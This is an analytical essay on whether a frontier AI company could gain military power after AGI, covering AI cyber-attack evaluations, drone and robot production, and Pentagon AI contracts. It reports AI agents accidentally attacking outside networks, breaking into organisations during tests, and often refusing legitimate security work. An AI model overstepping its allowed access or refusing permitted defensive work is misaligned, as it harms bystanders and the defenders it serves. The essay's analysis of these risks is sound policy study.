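An organisation that can break into a company's network still lacks most of what a military cyber force has. Military targets differ from company networks because armed forces keep important systems off the internet and use equipment that few outsiders have seen. The attacks with the greatest military effect would probably be on industrial machinery, such as that in power stations. On Cooling Tower, the AISI network that focuses on such machinery, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

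Attackers also need intelligence about their targets. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, depended on detailed knowledge of how one plant worked. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that operations of this kind favour strong states, because the planning and intelligence are much harder to come by than the code. An AI company has no spies or surveillance aircraft. Its models could partly make up for this by exploring a network once inside, much as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, but exploring takes time and increases the chance of discovery.

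Persistence is another gap. A military usually wants to keep its access for months and use it at a chosen moment, while defenders look for intruders and replace equipment. Zero Energy had no such defenders. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

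The hardest things for a company to acquire may be a political purpose and protection from retaliation. States attack one another's networks to win wars or change policies, and their armed forces help deter retaliation. A company would need a demand worth the risk, and enough employees willing to help or unable to notice. Its offices, staff and data centres are also inside states that can raid them. It could try to stay anonymous, but then it couldn't easily make a demand, because a victim has to know whom to obey. A company acting for its home government avoids much of this problem, but then the government has the military power.

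### Whether cyber attack can coerce a state

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or destroys something directly, from coercion, which uses the threat of harm to make someone else act. A company with no army can't occupy anything, so apart from sabotage, it would have to get its way by threats.

Most scholars of cyber conflict doubt that cyber threats work well. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyber attack had yet been an act of war and that the known cases were sabotage, espionage or subversion. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the damage is usually temporary, so an attacker gains little unless it can follow up with physical force. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid fits Gartzke's argument. It cut off roughly 225,000 customers, but the operators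 restored power within hours.

Making the threat believable is also difficult. A hacker who proves they can enter a system shows the defender what to fix, whereas a state can parade its tanks without making them less useful. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan add in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that the victim must understand the threat and trust that the harm will stop if it complies. An AI company whose agents have accidentally attacked strangers would struggle to convince a victim that the harm would stop.

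A 2022 attack on Costa Rica resembles the scenario fairly closely. Conti, a criminal gang, disabled computer systems across the government, including those for tax and customs, and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The president declared a national emergency, but the government refused to pay. Because Costa Rica is small and has no army, its refusal suggests that larger countries would also be hard to coerce this way. However, Conti had only human hackers and could not attack everything at once.

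Against the sceptics, OpenAI argued in August that AI changes the scale and speed of attacks, and the NCSC has told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The strongest argument is that a model could keep finding new flaws. Gartzke and others were writing about attackers with a small stock of expensive secrets, each of which loses most of its value once used. An attacker with a steady supply of flaws can demonstrate one attack and still threaten others, and can break into a system again after it is repaired. The model could also attack many organisations at once. At the Zero Energy price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which is trivial for a frontier AI company, although real targets would vary and many would be harder.

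AI doesn't remove every obstacle. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who gains one tends to lose some of the others. NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine, was intense but spread to companies around the world. AI clearly improves speed and perhaps intensity, but the accidents of 2026 suggest that control may get worse as the number of agents grows. Retaliation would be just as dangerous for the company, and greater damage might make it more likely.

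The answer therefore depends on what counts as military power. If the ability to do military-grade harm is enough, a frontier company five years after AGI would very probably qualify, and some people would say that OpenAI and Anthropic already come close. If a company must be able to force a state to give in, cyber capability alone seems unlikely to be enough. It would be more dangerous combined with something else, such as control of the state's own automated weapons.

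### How long a company's lead lasts

Companies gain little advantage from a cyber capability that everyone has. Those with the strongest cyber models keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own servers. Other companies publish theirs as "open weights", which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months.

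The lag looks even shorter if we count from the first success. AISI reported Mythos Preview's first complete run of The Last Ones in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's testing centre, reports that Kimi K3 completed the same network once in ten attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was due for open release by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview's reported success. But Kimi K3 was still behind on average, reaching step 17 while the best American models reached 28.5.

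The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. In a November 2026 test by A Security, an Israeli firm, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in a set of web applications, more than any closed model in the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, each confirmed finding cost $0.81 with DeepSeek and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol, though those figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. Turning a flaw into a serious attack is harder. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

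Open models have continued to improve since then. In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that by late October GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. The NCSC expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A lag of four to six months after Astra's release would put them between January and March, although AISI has warned that open models may not repeat closed models' recent jumps on the same schedule.

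Rival companies catch up sooner. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, within weeks of Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. A company can therefore expect to be the only one with a given level of skill for weeks or months, at least while several companies compete at the frontier and release what they build.

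That could change after AGI. The lag is measured from a closed model's release, so a company that kept its best model to itself would have a longer lead than the measured lag. A lag of a few months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, that model could handle tasks 16 to 128 times as long.

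Defenders also reduce a company's advantage by fixing flaws. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. But closed models often refuse legitimate security work. When Hugging Face was defending itself in July, it first tried American frontier models and then used the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

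Software fixes often take longer to install than to write. The NCSC wants organisations to patch within hours, which is realistic for a web browser but not for much of a country's infrastructure. jyn points out in *a year to fix security* that critical systems often need physical access or a carefully staged rollout, and that a patch for one operating system doesn't protect a power grid running an old version of another. The most important targets in a conflict are therefore likely to stay vulnerable longest, so a company with a lead of only a few months could still find many of them open to attack.

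## Building drones, robots and weapons

A cyber attack can't seize or guard a building, so a company that wanted its own force would need machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss militaries of drones and robots under AI control, and add that someone other than a state might build one from scratch. They think a company at the technological frontier could do so very rapidly. They make this claim in passing, and it depends on a much larger claim about how fast factories could multiply after AGI.

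### The industrial explosion

Today the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow, because new machines need people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AGI to remove this limit, because AI could do the planning and supervision while robots did the manual work. In what they call an industrial explosion, robots and factories could then build more robots and factories, and output would grow at a compound rate.

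Their simplest illustration assumes that a set of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and that three-quarters of the factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could pay for itself in under six months if it replaced five people on $50,000 a year and cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run. Returns like that would attract enormous investment, but factories might not be able to supply robots as fast as investors wanted them. The returns would also shrink as robots became common and their labour cheaper.

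Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured its own workers. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. This growth requires no new technology. It comes mainly from reinvestment, since people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

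These rates are for a fully automated economy, which nobody would have on the day AGI arrived. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Much of the five-year period in will_aldred's question could therefore pass before the industrial explosion was well under way. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply but not whether people would let them, or how many a single company would own.

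### From design to command

AGI would help most with *design*. A company could have thousands of AI engineers work on airframes, motors and guidance software at once and try most of their ideas in simulation. But today's designs are already good enough for a company to have drones. The standard weapon in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, and Just Security puts its price at $300 to $400. More complicated machines are hard to make even with a good design. AgiBot, the Chinese company that sells the most humanoid robots, told reporters that a working prototype, a design fit for mass production and a supply chain are "entirely separate challenges", according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

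*Materials* would probably not run short within five years. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Finished parts are a tighter limit, at least for robots with legs and arms. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, counts the parts in each kind of robot and compares them with world supply. The scarcest are reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Even if humanoid makers bought every reducer, current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Drones don't need reducers, and are most likely to run short of propellers and possibly chips.

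Where robots are made may be a bigger problem for AI companies than how many are made. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 97 per cent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and Denain and Rivière point out that the manufacturers' suppliers are in the same industrial clusters. Most leading AI developers are American. If one of them couldn't get Chinese parts, it could design robots that don't need them, or design machine tools to make the parts at home, but someone would still have to build and install the tools.

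*Factories* take 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, where converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. AGI could shorten the planning and catch mistakes before they delayed the work. It would do less to speed up heavy equipment deliveries, the curing of concrete or permits, at least until capable robots were plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries would face strong economic and military pressure to waive permits. That pressure would help a company that wanted an army much less than one its government trusted.

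Small drones partly avoid this problem because they are simple enough for people to assemble in workshops. Ukrainian News (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Russia's drone output in April 2026 was 117 per cent higher than a year earlier, while its production of tanks and other armoured vehicles was approaching capacity.

*Munitions* are harder for a private firm. Attack drones need warheads, which need a production line of their own. Ukraine's top commander says that Russia plans to make 7.8 million warheads in 2026, slightly more than the 7.3 million FPV drones it plans. AGI could improve the chemistry and run the plant, but explosives are dangerous to make, and their producers need isolated sites and official permission. Buying explosives by the tonne would also arouse suspicion, unlike buying motors and cameras. Even established arms makers with strong incentives to expand have struggled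 to do so quickly. Denain and Rivière calculate that American and European output of artillery shells grew by a factor of 1.7 a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

*Testing* would speed up less than design. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress wherever it depends on expensive or slow experiments. A simulator can find many faults, but someone still has to check outdoors that a weapon survives cold, vibration and radio jamming. The US Department of Defense, for example, runs competitive trials called Gauntlets. It planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Ukrainian manufacturers learn from combat every day. A company with no war to fight would have to rely much more on simulations, or sell to someone who was fighting.

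*Basing* means storing, charging, repairing and launching the machines, and protecting them on the ground. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that storage could be very compact. They calculate that 10 billion insect-sized drones, more than one for every person alive, would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, and infer that someone could build them quickly and in secret. They put the volume of a 4 by 4 by 2 centimetre drone at 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32, so the drones would fill about one and a quarter of their hangars. This hardly affects their point about storage. The main difficulty is production, since making 10 billion drones would take more than 600 years at the 2025 rate for drones of every kind. Small drones also have a short range, so a company could use them to defend its own sites but would need launch points near anything it wanted to attack. AGI could choose good sites,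 but the company would still need a landowner or a government to allow their use.

*Command* would change almost as much as design. An FPV drone currently needs its own pilot. Software that flew thousands together would let an AI company do without most of its soldiers, who could otherwise refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them. A chief executive with a human militia would have the same problem, but one with an automated force could need the cooperation of only a few people.

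But command also involves finding targets, keeping communications open and deciding what the force may do without asking. The United States has plenty of experienced officers and is still setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command for this work. It should be operational by 1 October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). AI companies have so far had trouble keeping software agents within bounds, and a drone that exceeded its instructions could kill people.

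### What five years of growth would produce

Suppose a company makes 100,000 armed drones a year when AGI arrives. If output doubles every year, it will make 3.2 million a year five years later. If output doubles every two years, it will make about 566,000. Both rates are within the range considered by Binder and by MacAskill and Moorhouse. These figures are for growth that starts immediately, and a company that first had to spend two years building factories would be making far fewer drones by then.

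For comparison with these totals, the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW, 2025), a Polish research institute, estimated that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs around 2,500, or 30,000 a year.

| Output doubles | Growth begins | Annual output after five years | Brigades it could fully supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| every year | at once | 3.2 million | 107 |
| every year | after two years | 800,000 | 27 |
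| every two years | at once | 566,000 | 19 |
| every two years | after two years | 283,000 | 9 |

Even the lowest of these would be a lot of weapons, and a government would have to take seriously any company with 283,000 new attack drones a year and the means to launch them. The drones would not amount to nine brigades, because a brigade also has infantry, artillery and vehicles, and drones alone can't hold ground for long.

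The starting figure matters as much as the growth rate. According to Bloomberg, the whole United States makes 100,000 combat drones a year, so an AI company starting at that rate would need to match the country's entire output before the five years began. If it started at 1,000 a year, five annual doublings would bring it to only 32,000 a year, about enough for one brigade.

Current production figures are rough because the governments at war have reasons to exaggerate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reported the Ukrainian defence ministry's plan, while Kyiv Post cited lower independent estimates. Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026) reported President Zelensky's claim of a higher figure. Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) reported the commander's claim about Russia.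 For humanoid robots, Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) has the newest count, from the market analysts Counterpoint Research.

| Machines | Period | Number | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones of all kinds, world | 2025 | about 16 million | estimate | Denain and Rivière |
| Military drones, Ukraine | 2025 | at least 4 million | reported output | Euromaidan Press |
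| Military drones, Ukraine | 2026 | 5 to 6 million | independent estimates | Kyiv Post |
| Military drones, Ukraine | 2026 | 7 million | ministry's plan | Euromaidan Press |
| Drones, Ukraine | mid-2026, annual rate | 10 million | president's claim | Struck-Feshchenko |
| FPV drones, Russia | 2026 | 7.3 million | Ukrainian claim about Russia's plan | Kyiv Post |
| Combat drones, United States | a year | about 100,000 | Bloomberg's figure | Euromaidan Press |
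| Humanoid robots, world | 2025 | about 16,000 | estimate | Denain and Rivière |
| Humanoid robots, world | January to September 2026 | over 38,000 | analysts' count | Vedomosti |

A company that started at 100,000 drones a year and doubled its output annually would still make fewer in its fifth year than Ukraine made in 2025. It would need just over six years to reach Ukraine's plan for 2026, and by then Ukraine would presumably be making more. If states' production grew as fast as the company's, the company would never catch up. In October, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported that Ukraine's defense ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025.

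On the other hand, production of a simple weapon can grow much faster than doubling every year. Ukraine's annual output of FPV drones rose from between 3,000 and 5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, doubling roughly every four months without AGI. A company could conceivably do the same. But Ukraine had more than 160 firms making FPV drones, according to its National Security and Defense Council, and a government that wanted as many as they could build and set aside about $23.5 billion in 2025 to buy Ukrainian-made drones. A company arming itself would have no such customer, and its government would probably be trying to stop it.

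An army of humanoids is much further off. World output in the first nine months of 2026 was under 50,000, though the total is uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. Most of the recent growth came from robots that serve customers in places like shops and amusement parks, while factories and warehouses were mostly still experimenting. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million, if demand surged at the end of 2027. Their range for drones starts at 100 to 200 million. They assume that people run the expansion, so production with AGI might well exceed these figures, but drones would still come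 first.

### Why data centres don't convert into armies

AI companies have the money. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. For comparison, a fact sheet by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), gives national military budgets for 2025.

| Spender | US dollars, billions |
|---|---|
| United States, military | 954 |
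| China, Russia, Germany and India combined, military | 732 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta combined, capital spending | 725 |
| China, military | 336 |
| Russia, military | 190 |
| One of the four firms, on average | 181 |
| Ukraine, military | 84 |

The average firm's investment budget is therefore almost as large as Russia's military budget, but it pays for chips, buildings, cooling and power equipment rather than armed forces. The firms expect to earn the money back by selling computing and AI services. A firm that diverted a large share to weapons would fall behind its competitors in AI, the source of its advantage, and its shareholders and lenders would notice. The total is also split among four rival firms, and part of it pays for computing that they rent to other companies.

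Matching a country's military budget for one year would not buy an equal military, even if every supplier agreed to sell, because countries build up their submarines, bases and trained officers over decades. In 2025 the United States allocated $13.9 billion to one class of conventionally armed submarine. China has increased its military spending every year for 31 years.

After AGI, a data centre could run the AI engineers, planners and pilots of an automated force. Their work might be the scarcest part of such a force, and a state without enough computing power would have to rent it. But a data centre provides little military power without drones, robots and weapons.

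A company would not need anything like a national budget to buy cheap drones. At $400 each, 3.2 million FPV drones would cost about $1.3 billion, under 1 per cent of an average firm's yearly investment. That excludes long-range drones, spare parts and launch equipment. OSW's figures for Ukraine, $23.5 billion for an expected 4.5 million drones, work out at about $5,200 each. At that price, 3.2 million drones would cost nearly $17 billion, which any of the four firms could still afford. By comparison, the US military invested a little over $6 billion in unmanned systems in the year to November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. A large AI company that wanted a drone force would find explosives, launch sites, willing staff and a tolerant government harder to get than the money.

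### AI companies already working on robots and weapons

Several AI companies work on military hardware with specialist partners. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve systems that defend against drones. Meta partnered with Anduril in 2025 to develop headsets for soldiers. The French developer Mistral is working with Helsing, a German defence firm that makes strike drones. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of drones.

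Google's work has concentrated on civilian robots. In March 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced models that control robots. The laboratory is also working with Apptronik, which makes humanoid robots. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

In the military projects, the AI company mainly contributes software, and the intended user is a government. This role could eventually give the company influence as a supplier, but it doesn't give the company weapons to command. To build a force, the company would have to do the manufacturing itself or buy a manufacturer. A company with tens of billions of dollars could probably buy one if regulators allowed it.

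Elon Musk's businesses come closest to having the parts under one person's direction. SpaceX has rockets, satellites and a frontier AI developer. Tesla, a separate company that Musk also runs, began making its Optimus humanoid robot on a production line in California in October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for making 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (Yi, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts, that the hands are the hardest to get right, and that Musk doesn't expect to supply other companies until around the end of 2027. A company that could make a million robots a year would have solved most of the manufacturing problem, although Optimus itself is not a weapon.

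### Bottlenecks, secrecy and exposed factories

Sceptics of explosive growth usually point to bottlenecks, since production can go no faster than its slowest step. Binder answers this well for labour shortages. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, that would take more than four years. The argument is weaker for physical parts, because spare workers can't substitute for a missing gear or warhead.

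Binder also argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few more years make little difference when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a long-range forecast, but will_aldred's question covers only the five years after AGI, whenever that comes, and a three-year delay would use up most of them.

An arms programme would also be hard to keep secret, because it needs factories, test ranges, explosives and many employees, any of which could alert a government early enough to act. A company could avoid much of this risk by building civilian machines first. If the world makes more than 100 million drones a year by 2030, a firm with a million delivery drones or warehouse robots would be unlikely to cause alarm. It could own them openly for years, then change their software overnight. This seems the most plausible way for a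 company to acquire a large force within five years of AGI. The company would still need weapons for the machines, and delivery drones aren't built to resist jamming, but the suspicious part of the programme would be much smaller and could come last.

Factories are also easy to attack. Ukraine's security council claims that long-range strikes have disabled 20 per cent of Russia's oil-refining capacity, and a robot plant is no easier to hide than a refinery. A company's own government wouldn't need missiles, because it could send the police or cut off the electricity. The company could spread production across many small workshops, as Ukraine has done to make millions of drones under bombardment. But Ukraine's workshops are protected by an army and air defences, while the company would have only the drones it had already built. It would therefore be most exposed at the start, when it had the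 fewest drones.

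## Contracts with armed forces and intelligence agencies

A company that sells AI to an army doesn't need its own explosives or launch sites, because the army already has them. The company's models can sort intelligence, plan operations and suggest targets. How much power this gives the company depends on what it still controls once the military has the model, which may include the weights, which requests the model refuses, the logs of what people ask it, and the off switch.

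### How a model reaches a military user

At first, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, trains the model to refuse certain requests, stores the logs and can close a customer's account. It gives up some of this control at each step in delivering the model to a military user.

The contract mainly affects refusals, because it sets out the uses the company will allow. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI developers were "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* reported that each had a two-year term. If a contract allows any lawful use, the limits are the law and the department's interpretation of it. A company that wants tighter limits has to write them into the contract or build them into the model.

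*Security clearance* determines who can see the logs of a model's use. The government grants clearances to people and premises and can withdraw them. Anthropic avoided much of the wait for clearance by working with Palantir, a data-analysis firm already approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI instead has its own cleared engineers working alongside government users. A developer with no cleared staff can't check how anyone is using its model, even if its contract gives it the right to.

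In *hosting*, the developer or a cloud company installs a copy of the model's weights in a data centre approved for the right "impact level", the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 hold classified data. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of this computing. Google has a version of its cloud with no internet connection that the Pentagon has cleared for level 6. The logs stay inside the classified network, and whoever runs the data centre can stop the model. The government can physically reach the weights, but encryption and the contract may prevent officials from copying or changing them.

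*Integration* connects the model to the software that people use. The Maven Smart System, for which Palantir is the lead contractor, combines battlefield data and has been used in Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's own portal for AI assistants. Whoever runs such a platform chooses which model answers a request and what data it receives, and can replace the model without changing much for the user. Palantir and the Pentagon therefore each have their own off switch, and probably their own logs.

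*Tuning* adapts a model to military work, which can include changing what it refuses to do. The developer of a closed model normally does the tuning and so keeps control of the refusals. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive described his company as the first to provide custom models for national security customers. But the Pentagon can inspect and modify open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron itself, and with enough skill it could train the refusals out of them without asking Nvidia.

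The developer keeps the most control over updates. If it stops sending new versions to a classified network, the old model still works but falls behind. At the pace AISI measured for cyber tasks, a year-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as a new one can, and faster progress after AGI would widen that gap.

OpenAI and Anthropic have described very different arrangements for their classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company's models will run only in the cloud, behind its own "safety stack", with cleared OpenAI staff involved. The safety stack includes classifiers, filters that check whether a request crosses one of the company's red lines. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* adds that OpenAI can update these classifiers. A classifier has to read a request to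 check it, so OpenAI's software must inspect classified traffic, though staff at its headquarters can't necessarily do so. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no view of its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them.

| | OpenAI's model in a classified cloud | Anthropic's model on a classified network | An open model such as Nemotron |
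|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In an approved cloud, not on drones or other devices | On an approved network | The Pentagon can hold and alter its own copy |
| Refusals | OpenAI trains the model and runs the filters | Anthropic sets them before delivery | The Pentagon can change them |
| Logs | Inside the network; cleared OpenAI staff may see some | Inside the network; Anthropic says it can't see them | The Pentagon's |
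| Off switch | The network's operator; perhaps OpenAI, through its filters | The network's operator | The Pentagon's |

OpenAI emphasised its control because it was answering critics who thought it had given the military too much freedom, while Anthropic, which was arguing in court that it could not interfere with military operations, emphasised that it lacked control. Both accounts could be true, since the technology allows either arrangement.

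Keeping a model in the cloud limits its use in weapons, because a drone can't reach the model when its radio link is jammed. But the model could still choose the drone's targets before take-off or write the software that flies it.

### The agreements since 2025

Frontier developers received their first large military contracts in July 2025, when the Pentagon's office for data and AI gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract allows the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million, but it may spend far less. The companies were to develop AI agents for national security work. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

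In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Anthropic's Claude was still the only model available on classified networks in mid-February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By the end of that month, xAI and OpenAI had reached their own agreements for classified use.

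On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks (levels 6 and 7). The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, which by then included xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, was not among them. The companies have very different roles. Some mainly provide computing, while Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model.

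A Pentagon official said that some of the companies in the announcement had active contracts and others had yet to sign formal ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. The department did not disclose how much it would pay. OpenAI said its part of the announcement referred to the deal it had made earlier in the year.

"Lawful operational use" may mean different things in different agreements. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that guardrails were negotiable and that the companies had different views on them. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), one company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Nvidia's agreement refers to civil liberties and constitutional rights, according to someone familiar with the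 deal.

In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the department had given Congress almost no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. She also wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. If that is right, a contract that allows all lawful uses would permit such weapons unless it separately banned them.

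On 31 August, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. Both are cleared for level 5, so they handle sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, described ChatGPT Mil as working mostly on documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September military users of Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok.

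The number of people using GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The Pentagon counted over 1.3 million users by May, and Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million two months later. But these totals don't show how much the armed forces rely on AI. Someone who uses it to fill in a travel form could go back to doing it by hand, but a headquarters that had reorganised its intelligence work around a model would find it much harder to stop using it.

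Evidence points to both deep and shallow use. A Pentagon team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official also complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, although the department had announced in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Many of those agents may be simple, or access may vary between offices.

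Civilian agencies have continued to buy from Anthropic. In October 2026 the company agreed to give government bodies a 40 per cent discount with no minimum spending, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. A company can therefore lose its military business and still sell to civilian agencies.

### The documents that The Intercept obtained

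The most detailed evidence about these deals comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, through which The Intercept, an American news site, obtained more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments from the July 2025 awards, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The prototypes covered uses from logistics to "warfighting" and became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

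All four contracts include a clause under which the company and the Pentagon share data with each other. This makes the relationship closer than an ordinary software sale. The company learns what the military needs and where its own models fail, which could help it build the next version and win the next contract.

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers of future AI models. The contracts' stated reason is that the developers know best what is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest in comments reproduced in the institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. She would prefer independent assessments, especially after the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' networks during tests.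 Both points seem right. The developers have knowledge that the Pentagon needs, but they also have an interest in which risks it worries about, and officials who can't check their forecasts have to trust them.

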